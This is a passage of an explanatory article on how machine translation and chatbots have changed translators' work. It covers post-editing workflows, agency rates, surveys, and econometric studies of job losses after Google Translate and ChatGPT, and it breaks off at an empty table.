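# How fast AI has changed professional work: translation, legal document review and radiology

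## How a change in a workflow is dated and measured

Translators, litigation lawyers and radiologists have worked with artificial intelligence for longer than most professionals. Machine translation has used neural networks since 2016, and many translation agencies now pay people to post-edit, or correct a machine's draft, instead of translating from scratch. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must find and hand over the relevant documents. Since 2012, lawyers have trained classifiers on their own decisions to rank or sort the documents they have not yet read. Radiologists have software that moves urgent scans up the queue and, in some breast-screening programmes, replaces one of the two people who would otherwise read each image.

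Economists' findings on what happened to this work and the people who do it vary a good deal. Radiologist employment has grown since a 2016 forecast that AI would replace the profession, while translators have lost ground on both jobs and pay. Much of the variation is real, but some arises because people date the start of the change from different events and judge its end by different measures.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

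Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A workflow is the sequence of tasks that turns a request into finished work, along with who or what does each one. A translator, for example, reads the source text, looks up terms, drafts, revises and delivers. A new tool can remove a task, as when a classifier sets aside documents that a lawyer would have had to open. It can change the order, as when software moves a scan with a suspected brain bleed ahead of routine ones. It can also change a task from doing the work to checking it, as in post-editing, where a translator corrects a machine translation instead of drafting one.

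The time saved depends on how AI changes the workflow. Removing a task saves all the time it took. Reordering cases by urgency saves the worker no time, but urgent patients wait less. Checking AI output saves time only if it is faster than doing the work from scratch, and it can be slower. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but with its predictions the radiologists took longer and were no more accurate on average.

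Automating one task also affects the rest of the job. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a finished product's quality equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole. If a worker splits eight hours evenly among four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, the product's quality is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and their qualities multiply to about 19. The product's quality then rises as long as the machine's quality on its task is above 0.84, compared with the worker's 2. Partial automation can therefore make a worker more valuable, until the machine takes over the last task. Imas adds that firms have the strongest reason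 to pay for automation in jobs with few tasks, because there it can eliminate the whole wage.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Much public argument about AI and jobs relies on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the best-known version, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as directly exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that around 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Adoption is a separate measure of whether people use the tool at work. Displacement is the loss of work that people would have done, or earned money from, without the tool. It can happen without layoffs, because a firm can stop hiring instead.

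Two jobs with the same average exposure to AI can have very different prospects. Suppose AI could do 60% of every task in one job, and in another could do six tasks out of ten completely and the other four not at all. Both jobs average 60%, but only the second worker can shift her time to tasks that AI can't do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) therefore measures the spread of exposure across a role's tasks as well as the average, and puts roles with high exposure and little spread in a "displacement" class. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), junior workers tend to cover a narrower set of tasks than experienced ones, so the same occupational score can mean different things for a junior and an experienced worker in the same office.

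del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list weaknesses common to all these scores. The scores take today's workflow as fixed, although the most important tools change the workflow itself. They leave out costs and wages and give no likelihood of adoption. They rest on the opinions of experts, or of AI models, about what AI can do. And researchers have no agreed reading of a high score: it might mean that the occupation will vanish, or that its members need a training course.

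Some researchers have tried to measure actual use more closely by building scores from chatbot logs. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) tests this approach by running the same employment regression ten times, changing only the source of the logs. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign reversed when the logs came from business users instead of consumer users of the same company's chatbot. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude but make up 3.4% of US employment, so a score built from these logs partly reflects who the customers are.

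### Four dates

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. Putting a year on each stage gives four dates for any case:

1. when a usable tool existed, meaning one that a practitioner could have relied on for some part of real work;
2. when some organisation first used it routinely, beyond a trial;
3. when most practitioners' work had changed;
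4. when jobs or pay visibly moved.

Chatbots in Denmark show how far apart a tool's release, its adoption by employers, its routine use and its measurable effects can be. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including lawyers, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by late 2024 most employers in these occupations had taken some initiative on chatbots. Whether use had become routine is arguable. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one for work but only 28% used one daily. Effects on pay and hours had not appeared two years after the launch, when average earnings and hours had moved by no more than 2% in either direction.

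Each date is imprecise. Tools improve continuously, so the year in which one became usable is a matter of judgement, and a famous product launch may mark a jump in public awareness more than in capability. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, make this point about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They also observe that hiring responds to what employers expect of future tools, so the fourth date could in principle come before the third. But the experiment they cite gives this little support, because employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimate of how much work it could do without changing their hiring plans.

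### The arithmetic of employment

One identity connects a faster workflow to the number of jobs:

workers needed = volume × hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

A hypothetical translation agency handles one million words a month. Each translator works 160 hours a month (20 eight-hour days) and translates 2,500 words a day, or 3.2 hours per thousand words. The agency therefore needs 1,000 × 3.2 ÷ 160 = 20 translators. With post-editing, each translator completes 5,000 words a day. That takes 1.6 hours per thousand words, so the agency needs only ten translators. It would have work for all 20 only if volume doubled.

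Whether volume doubles depends on price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage increase in the amount customers buy when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, a price cut multiplies volume by (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε). If the agency cuts its price by 40%, volume doubles when 0.6^(−ε) = 2, which gives ε = ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.6), or about 1.36. With an elasticity of 1, the same cut raises volume to 1.67 million words, and the agency needs about 17 people.

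Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the simpler rule that better technology adds jobs in an industry when elasticity is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1. The rule assumes that price falls in proportion to the labour saved. If the invented agency had halved its price, the threshold would be 1. It is 1.36 because the agency passed on only part of the saving. The more of the saving an intermediary keeps, the more responsive customers have to be for employment not to fall.

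Elasticity of demand also changes over an industry's life. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the work needed more than tripled. People had wanted far more cloth than they could afford. Bessen puts the elasticity for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, for steel at 3.49 in 1860 and 0.16 in 1982, and for cars at 6.77 in 1910 and 0.15 in 2007. Once people own enough of a product, lower prices add few sales, so further productivity gains reduce employment. Bessen's model covers technology that makes workers faster. If customers accept raw machine output, hours per unit fall to zero, and growth in volume can't bring the work back.

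### What each measure leaves out

**Headcount** is the obvious measure, but it is slow to reflect change. Michigan Public (2024), a public radio station, reported official US figures showing that the number of translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, a period when free machine translation became universal. Headcount can rise even when a technology has prevented some jobs from being created. The US figures also combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech, and a change in data collection makes them less reliable after 2018. **Share of all employment** corrects for growth in the wider economy, but it can fall just because other sectors grew faster. Both measures usually leave out the self-employed. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that translators' share of US employment is down almost 20% from its peak, but its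 data cover only employees, and many translators are freelancers.

**Relative pay**, the occupation's typical wage compared with the average for the whole economy, can reveal a loss of bargaining power that headcount does not. But if the worst-paid workers leave the occupation, its average pay rises even though nobody got a raise. **Price per unit** often moves first. A subtitle translator told the Financial Times that one large agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing, in which translators correct machine translations. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour, and the price alone does not show whether he can, since the two rates are for different work.

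**Job adverts** appear quickly and describe the skills employers want. But they record intentions, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. **Freelance contracts and earnings** on online platforms react even faster, since there is no notice period and little regulation. Adverts and contracts can give very different results. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, one team found that adverts for freelance writing fell by 30% after ChatGPT's release, relative to manual-intensive work. Another found that freelancers in exposed writing occupations had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. The first study measures demand across a platform, while the second measures what happened to individual freelancers. Both cover only a small part of the labour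 market, and in platform data a translator who moves a regular client off the platform looks the same as one who lost the client.

The identity requires **hours per unit**, which organisations rarely publish. Experiments measure it for narrow tasks, usually with optimistic results. The review gives productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, whereas Danish workers reported average time savings of about 3% across their whole jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks. **Turnaround time**, from request to delivery, is easier to record but is a poor measure of labour. A scan that takes ten minutes to read may wait six hours in a queue, and software that cuts the wait to one hour does not change the reading time.

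Surveys are almost the only way to learn how people use a tool and which tasks they have dropped or taken on. Their accuracy depends on people's memory and candour and on who replies. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people to their 2024 round and received 25,000 responses, a good result for a survey. Most national samples are too small to study a single occupation. Unemployment claims don't depend on survey answers, but they omit anyone who moved to a worse job without claiming and many new graduates who cannot claim.

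### Estimating what would have happened without the tool

Displacement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tool. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers estimate it, most often with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a tool arrives that handles French but not yet Finnish, and the number of translators into French falls from 100 to 90 while the number into Finnish rises from 100 to 105. A before-and-after count for French gives a loss of 10, but if French would otherwise have grown like Finnish, the loss is 15. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, by Yilmaz and colleagues, uses a similar method to study Google's switch to neural translation in 2016–17. It compares language pairs on a freelance platform before and after the new system reached them, and finds a 13–20% drop in transactions for routine translation.

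Brynjolfsson and colleagues use US payroll records to compare employment in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap, and most of the gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. The paper presents these results as descriptive and does not estimate how much of the change AI caused.

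The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) warns that this assumption mainly fails if the groups were already drifting apart, or if something else hit one of them at about the same time. Frank and colleagues argue that both happened around ChatGPT's launch. The risk of claiming unemployment benefit in exposed US occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before the launch, as interest rates were starting to climb. Ignoring interest rates gives a large estimated effect after the launch, which becomes insignificant once they are included. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge some earlier divergence in their own data but reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that rates do not explain why the slump should fall on the young. Interest rates seem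 to explain the start of the slump well, but its persistence less well.

Another approach measures actual use instead of exposure by comparing firms that adopted the tool with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations, but found that adopting workplaces were not driving it. This comparison can also mislead, because an agency that post-edits machine translations may take clients from one that does not. Adopters then gain staff relative to their rivals even while the trade as a whole shrinks.

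Adopters also differ from non-adopters before they adopt. Cities where people use Google Translate heavily may have a lot of foreign trade and so employ more translators anyway, in which case a simple comparison could hide any job losses caused by the software. Researchers can address this with an instrumental variable, something that leads some places to use the tool more and affects jobs only through that use. They divide its effect on jobs by its effect on use. If it raises the share of firms using the software by ten percentage points and lowers translator employment by 2%, the implied effect of full adoption is a 20% drop, at least for firms like those that responded. The division also magnifies errors. If the share had risen by only one point, any error in the employment estimate would be multiplied by 100.

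Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrument to study Google Translate across 695 US local labour markets, along with placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where no effect ought to appear. In an article for the discussion forum Convoco, they estimate that about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023 were not. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) built an instrument by combining each industry's adoption of AI with the mix of industries in each US commuting zone, an area within which people live and work, and found that AI reduced local employment between 2000 and 2020. An instrument must affect employment only through AI, a demanding requirement that no statistical test can fully confirm. An area with many banks would score high on the commuting-zone measure, but it would have lost jobs in the 2008 financial crisis even if the banks had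 not adopted AI.

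## Post-editing: how translation agencies changed the translator's job

Most commercial translation goes through an agency, which finds a freelancer to translate the client's text and keeps part of the fee. The agency decides what the freelancer works on and usually sets the rate per word. Machine translation changed translators' work mainly through these two decisions. Agencies began commissioning post-editing, at a lower rate, for jobs they would previously have commissioned as translation.

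### How the workflow changed

In the original workflow, a project manager assigned the text, a translator researched the terms and wrote the translation, a second linguist revised it, and the agency delivered it. During the 1990s agencies added translation memories, which are databases of past translations, usually stored sentence by sentence. If a new manual repeats a sentence from last year's, the software supplies the old translation as an exact match. If the sentence is only similar, the software supplies a fuzzy match, which the translator adapts. Agencies began to pay less for matched words, and such discounts still exist. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland in 2024 and early 2025. Those in Belgium reported such discounts in 72% of the word-priced translation arrangements they had with agencies.

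Neural machine translation arrived in 2016 and produced drafts in the common languages that were good enough to correct. Agencies then used it to fill in the segments that had no match in their translation memory, and sent translators the whole file to post-edit. By 2020 the practice was common enough that researchers could survey 50 experienced post-editors at a single Spanish agency. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), an annual poll backed by the industry's trade associations, agencies reported using machine translation in more than half of their projects.

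Individual translators took up post-editing more slowly, partly because many refused the work. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, 57% of respondents said they turned post-editing down because it was dull or badly paid. In a UK survey published in 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of respondents' work, though it made up more than half for nearly a fifth of them. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) compared these results with their own survey of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. More of the Quebec respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing.

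Some agencies now have a large language model correct the draft before a human translator sees it. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, describe the process at their own agency, Welocalize. The software first searches the translation memory and keeps any match of 75% or better. A machine translation system drafts the rest. A language model then corrects everything except the exact matches, using the client's style guide and earlier translations that people have reviewed. In their data, 36% of segments were exact matches, 19% were partial matches and 45% were machine drafts.

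Sixty professional translators compared the output of five such systems without knowing which was which. They ranked Google Translate's drafts first 44% of the time, and 57% of the time after a language model had corrected them. Google's raw output needed about 21 edits per 100 words to match the human version, and the corrected output needed 12. Some of that gain comes from the client's own material, which Google Translate did not receive. The full production chain did worse than this simpler combination, apparently because of old translations. Fuzzy matches, which are old translations of similar text, made up 19% of its segments and 33% of its severe errors.

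A post-editor who checks a draft properly has to read every segment in both languages, however good the draft is. Agencies reduce this reading with quality estimation, in which software scores each machine-translated segment without a human translation for comparison. Segments that score above a threshold set by the agency go unchecked. In a hypothetical job of 1,000 segments with Welocalize's mix, the post-editor sees 640 if the agency trusts the 360 exact matches. If the agency also passes the best-scoring half of the 450 machine drafts, she sees 415, and at a per-word rate she is paid only for those.

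The right threshold depends on the text. In the Welocalize test, Google's raw translations averaged 0.09 severe errors per segment in marketing copy and 0.33 in texts about medical devices. The *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) of the European Association for Machine Translation describe a method that uses several AI models to select translations a client can publish without human editing.

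Delivery with no human step is already common in China. Translation companies there deliver nearly 30% of tasks by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation with post-editing, according to figures from the 2026 report on the Chinese translation industry. Peng Tianyang, a translation school dean in Beijing, cites them in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article. *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (2026), a Huanqiu news article on the same report, puts the combined share at just over 66% of projects in 2025. Some of the remaining third also involves machines, since 99.1% of professional translators said they worked with them in some way.

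The evidence elsewhere is weaker. The Financial Times was told in 2026 that more companies were dropping post-editing because they were satisfied with the raw output. In October, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) also described the temptation to skip post-editing. Almost all British agencies use AI, according to their trade association, but the extent varies widely (ATC, 2026).

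Much machine translation never reaches an agency. Colliander reports that Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month. Translating that much by hand would take 20 million people, each working 20 days a month at 2,500 words a day. Nearly all of what Google Translate handles is text that nobody would have paid a person to translate, so the figure is a poor measure of how far machines have displaced translators.

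For post-editing, the four dates used for each case span roughly eight years. A usable tool existed in 2016, and agencies were using post-editing routinely by 2020. By about 2024 most agency projects in Europe involved it, although the UK figures suggest that translators still spent most of their working hours on other work. Freelancers first reported a general fall in prices in the 2024 edition of the European survey.

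### What agencies pay

Girletti and Lefer collected actual rates, which translation researchers have rarely done. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, 40% less, before any translation-memory discount. Translators interviewed by the Financial Times reported larger cuts. One who translates legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had reduced word rates by about half when they brought in post-editing. The subtitle translator's rate fell 70%, from $5 to $1.50 a minute.

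The Belgian rate for translating from scratch has barely changed since 2018, when it was also about €0.10 per word, though inflation has reduced its value. A freelancer's average income per word can still fall even if rates stay the same. If half of her words move from translation at €0.10 to post-editing at €0.06, she averages €0.08, a fifth less.

Surveys of translators disagree about prices. The European survey of 2024, which drew 919 freelancers from 49 countries, was the first in its series to record an overall decline in both prices and workload. Another European survey that year, with about 600 respondents, found that rates had held steady or risen for roughly 70%. These results may differ partly because a translator's rate for translation can stay the same while the average price of her work falls.

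Freelancers were gloomier in the 2025 edition. Fewer than half thought their work offered a viable long-term career, 23% were considering leaving, and 57% said they earned enough. These answers probably understate the trade's problems, because people who have already left do not fill in the questionnaire, and the number of freelancers taking part fell by 29% in a year. But a survey about AI may also attract those it has hurt. In Quebec, 29.4% of respondents were thinking of leaving because of AI, but only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed the survey, and almost half of those who stated their experience had worked for more than 20 years.

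*The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a conference presentation by the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the 2026 European survey on a gradual shift "from pure production to a broader spectrum of language-related services". The survey's panellists discussed how freelancers could respond, for example by learning AI tools, specialising, adding services such as editing and marketing, or looking for direct clients, though the 2025 survey had found that most of those who wanted more direct clients had not got them. When CIOL polled its own members at the start of 2026, 42% were pessimistic about their work prospects for the year, while the majority were optimistic or neutral (Hebblethwaite, *Work Prospects for Linguists*, 2026).

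Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the major employer of the country's translators, has announced that it will shed 25% of its workforce by 2030.

### How much time the machine saves

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a randomised experiment to measure how much time translators saved by using AI. He recruited 300 translators with at least a year of professional experience through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr. Equal numbers translated from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translated one text without help, as a baseline, and then five more business, academic or literary texts that took about ten minutes each. Merali randomly assigned each translator either no AI or one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of computing power. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants earned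 $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for every text that scored six or more.

In Merali's experiment, translators took 414 seconds per text with AI and 601 without it, a saving of 31%. Their average grade was 4.71 with AI and 4.51 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Better models clearly helped more, with each tenfold increase in training compute cutting the time by another 12.3% and raising the grade by a quarter of a point. The weakest models may therefore have added little or nothing to quality. The strongest model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so today's models probably save more time than the 31% average.

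Slower translators gained more from better models. A tenfold increase in compute cut their time by 21.1%, against 4.9% for the faster half. Merali calls the two groups low-skill and high-skill, but he sorted them by how quickly they finished the baseline text, so some of the "low-skill" translators may just have been careful. These figures measure the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of having AI at all.

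### Why faster work did not raise pay

In Merali's experiment the price per text was fixed, so translators kept the value of every minute they saved. Earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in compute. Agencies also pay by output, but they cut the price when they supplied the draft. To earn the same per hour after a 40% cut in the word rate, a translator has to cut her time per word by 40%. Merali's 31% is not enough for any of the cuts that translators have reported:

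| Cut in rate | Who reported it | Time saving needed to keep hourly pay | Hourly pay with a 31% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Belgian freelancers, on average | 40% | 13% lower |
| About 50% | A legal, financial and academic translator | 50% | 27% lower |
| 70% | A subtitle translator | 70% | 56% lower |

Agencies had several reasons to expect that translators would accept lower rates for post-editing. Translators already earned less for words supplied by translation-memory software. Many freelancers told Girletti and Lefer that agency rates were not negotiable, and some in Switzerland complained of competitors abroad who charged far less. If AI also helps slower translators catch up with faster ones, as Merali's results suggest, an agency can more easily replace someone who refuses a rate.

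Clients can also use raw machine translation for very little money. Nunziatini and Speroni put the cost of Google Translate at about $1 per language for 600 segments, or about 4,700 words at their average segment length. At the average Belgian agency rate, a post-editor would charge about €280 for the same words. Almost the whole price of a post-edited text therefore pays for human correction, and clients will pay it only while the corrected version is worth that much more to them than the raw one. That difference in value shrinks as the machine output improves.

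Agencies don't seem to have kept all of the saving. Half of the agencies in the 2025 European survey said AI was hurting their business, either because clients sent out less work or because they pushed down post-editing rates. In China the industry's output fell in 2025, although Peng points out that the official figures exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. Price pressure also predates ChatGPT. In the 2022 European survey, 77% of independent language professionals were worried about it, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022). Clients have probably received a large part of the gain, and people who now read free translations have received another part.

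The rates Swiss freelancers charge show that the form of contract matters. Those who post-edited for direct clients charged an average of CHF 94 an hour, slightly more than the CHF 90 they charged for revising human translations. Only 25 of them gave a post-editing rate, and Swiss translators in the survey were more experienced than Belgian ones. But under an hourly fee, the client pays for the extra time needed to fix a bad draft, which a translator paid by the word has to absorb. Of the 81 Belgians who named a preferred way to be paid for post-editing, 59 chose by the hour, but agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 arrangements that Belgians described. Hourly billing protects the rate, but translators still bill fewer hours if the work goes faster.

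### The complaint that checking is no quicker

Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". To check a draft thoroughly, he has to study the source text and the machine's version side by side. The post-editors at the Spanish agency similarly complained in 2020 that rates did not reflect the mental and technical effort. Merali's 31% saving does little to refute these complaints because it mostly measures something other than the effort they describe.

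The main difference is the standard of quality. Merali's graders gave AI-assisted work an average of 4.7 out of 7, below the 6 that earned a bonus. He measured how much faster people produce a middling translation of a short text, while Rawson was describing how long it takes to be sure that nothing is wrong. A fluent draft makes that harder because clumsy wording no longer reveals mistranslations. Experts quoted by Colliander warn that errors become harder to find as the output sounds more natural, and a marketing translator in the CIOL presentation says the same of readers who are not language professionals.

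How closely a post-editor has to check also depends on the type of text. The medical-device texts had one severe error in every three segments, so a post-editor can't safely skim any segment, while marketing copy had one in every eleven, so many segments need only a glance.

Post-editing also takes at least as long as reading the text. When a better system halves the number of corrections, the translator types less but reads just as much. Researchers have tried highlighting the words that software rates as doubtful, to direct the translator's attention, but have found little or no gain in speed. Girletti's earlier research in the language departments of Swiss companies showed that post-editing takes longer than revising a colleague's translation, so translators have to rush when a client allows the same time for both.

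The complaint is therefore believable for demanding texts and for translators who were already fast, but much less so for the trade as a whole. Agencies that set a flat discount ignore these differences and apply an assumed average saving to contracts and instruction leaflets alike. Translators can recover their hourly pay by checking less closely, but those interviewed by the Financial Times describe being torn between doing that and the fear of letting an error through.

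### Deskilling, and the contrast with software developers

The Financial Times argues that post-editing has lowered the skill of the translation workforce. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and as they leave, less skilled and experienced people replace them. The job that remains is more mechanical. Petr Čermoch, the subtitle translator, called it "boring and bland and lifeless".

The newspaper contrasts this with experienced software developers, who write less code now that AI agents write it for them. They spend more time deciding what to build, coordinating people and agents, and applying their own taste. AI tools have so far favoured experts in software and undercut them in translation. John, who co-wrote the article, attributes the difference to which part of each job AI took over. Typing code was the routine step of carrying out a solution the developer had already worked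 out. Finding the right words in another language was the creative part of translating, and translators are left with checking.

The argument rests largely on interviews. If Rawson is right, thorough checking requires more skill than drafting, because translators have to understand the source as well as before and also catch plausible mistakes in a draft they did not write. Agencies are no longer willing to pay for as much skill, but it is less clear that good post-editing requires less.

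Agencies had long since taken client contact and project management away from freelance translators, leaving them little beyond drafting and checking. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more on the job's many other tasks, but these freelancers had few other tasks to turn to. If this limited their ability to adapt, translators who deal with clients themselves should be doing better than those who work through agencies. Swiss freelancers, who rely less on agencies, were happier with their incomes than Belgian ones (60% satisfied against 38%), though higher Swiss living standards and the longer experience of the Swiss sample could account for some of the gap.

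Job satisfaction has held up better than income. In the same survey, 64% of Belgian and 73% of Swiss freelancers were satisfied with their work overall, most often because they enjoyed translating, which post-editing leaves them less of. In the UK survey, translators who did more post-editing felt less fairly paid, less suited to their jobs and less engaged with the companies that sent them work.

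Post-editing also affects translators' professional status. In April 2025 the Danish translators' and authors' associations declared that post-editing a machine-translated book should not count as translation. Slator's *Should Linguists Be Credited for Book Post-Editing* explains that post-editors had been credited as translators and had been collecting the payments Denmark makes when libraries lend a book.

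The loss of skill may become permanent at the training stage, because trainees used to learn on simple, general texts that machines now translate. Bowker and Rodrigues asked Quebec translators whether AI had changed their willingness to supervise student placements. Of the 48 who were in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing and 7 were more willing. In the European survey, the share of freelancers with under two years' experience who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025.

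## Translators' jobs and earnings after Google Translate and ChatGPT

Post-editing lowered the price of translators' work. Economists have also tried to measure how much of the work disappeared after three events. Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010 and moved it to neural networks in 2016 and 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence on the app comes from employment data across the United States over more than a decade. Most of the evidence on neural translation and ChatGPT comes from websites where clients hire freelancers by the job.

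### The app and the jobs that never appeared

When the Google Translate app came out, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was projecting that the number of interpreters and translators would grow 22% between 2008 and 2018. The agency attributed this growth to wider international ties and a growing number of residents who did not speak English, according to Media Dis-n-Dat's *Interpreter jobs expected to be employment growth area* (2010), a blog post that reprints the forecast.

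Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared their 695 local labour markets, using Google searches to estimate interest in Google Translate in each one. After 2010, jobs for translators and interpreters grew more slowly where interest was higher. Two summaries of the study, Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025) and Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), put the effect at about 0.7 for each 1% increase in use, which Coconote gives in percentage points of employment growth. On that reading, if use in one city rose by 10% more than elsewhere, translator employment that would have grown by 20% grew by 13%.

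The estimate implies that machine translation kept about 28,000 U.S. jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. The BLS counted about 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, according to Slator, which is about a quarter below the 106,300 there would have been otherwise. The shortfall averages a little over 2,000 jobs a year, few enough that employers could have reached it without dismissing anyone.

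Llanos-Paredes and Frey found the same negative relationship when they used their instrumental variable, and their placebo tests supported it. They also analysed millions of job adverts and found that demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills had weakened where people used machine translation more. Because employers write job adverts, the search data seem to track something that affects employers as well as tourists and students. In his Convoco essay, Frey says the effect was milder in IT and engineering.

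Gomes's *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* reports several objections from Gabriel Fairman, whose company, wxrks, sells translation software and published the piece. His main objection is that people who search for Google Translate want to read a web page, while the companies that pay for most translation buy it through procurement teams on long contracts. He also says that agencies rarely advertise for translators because they already have freelancers they trust, and that jobs missing from the United States may exist in Brazil or Vietnam.

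Relying on consumer searches is a real weakness of the measure, but it is less of a problem for the result. If searches were unrelated to paid translation, translator employment should have grown at about the same rate in high-search and low-search places. An unreliable measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. It would produce a false effect only if search interest were correlated with something else that held back translators' jobs, which the instrument and placebo tests address.

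Fairman's objection applies more strongly to the national total. A freelancer in Ohio can translate for a bank in New York, so if the bank switches to software, the loss appears in Ohio's figures. Comparing places mostly captures work for local clients, such as clinics, schools, law firms and small exporters. If corporate buyers cut back everywhere at once, the comparison misses it and 28,000 is too low. If some of the work moved from high-use areas to low-use ones, 28,000 is too high.

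His other two points are weaker. The finding about translators' jobs doesn't depend on whether agencies advertise, because it comes from employment data. According to Coconote, that data included the American Community Survey, a census survey of households that also counts the self-employed. Offshoring would explain the pattern only if firms sent more work abroad from the places where people used Google Translate most.

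Frey notes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of about 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so unless the figures already allow for inflation, the industry's income fell in real terms.

### Neural translation, language by language

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal found that routine translation jobs fell 13–20% after Google switched to neural translation. Their comparison is cleaner than most because it covers only translators on the same freelance marketplace in the same economy. Its weakness is that jobs in the languages Google covered first may have been following a different trend anyway.

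Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that prices on the marketplace did not change significantly, so translators earned less because they got fewer jobs. Agency translators who did post-editing still got work, but at a lower rate. A small client who hires a freelancer directly can stop hiring, and has little reason to bargain when the alternative is free.

The fall was confined to routine translation. Transcreation, which is rewriting a text such as an advertisement to work in another culture, showed no detectable change in 2016–17. The published version of the study, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, follows the same marketplace through 2022 and 2023 and finds that ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of work, by much more than neural translation had.

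One likely reason is that Google's system translated the sentence it was given, whereas a client can ask a chatbot for a slogan that will amuse teenagers in Madrid. More broadly, according to the paper, findings about which work is hard to automate with one generation of AI do not reliably apply to the next.

### ChatGPT and the freelancers

ChatGPT became available in most major languages at once, so researchers can't compare translators whose languages it reached early with those whose languages it reached late. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024) instead uses construction designers as the comparison group, because earlier research had rated construction among the industries least affected by ChatGPT. The study draws on the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers from a freelance platform with users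 in more than 180 countries.

They paired each translator with a designer who had similar experience, number of jobs, prices and client ratings before ChatGPT's release, which left 2,276 people. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 to avoid the holidays and any early reaction to ChatGPT. They did the same for web developers.

Translators took 9.0% fewer translation jobs than the comparison implied they would have, and earned 29.7% less from them. Web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. The paper explains the contrast by what ChatGPT could do at the time. It could complete most of a typical translation job, but on a website it could only help, by checking code or suggesting functions. Two alternative methods gave the same directions and smaller effects:

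| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
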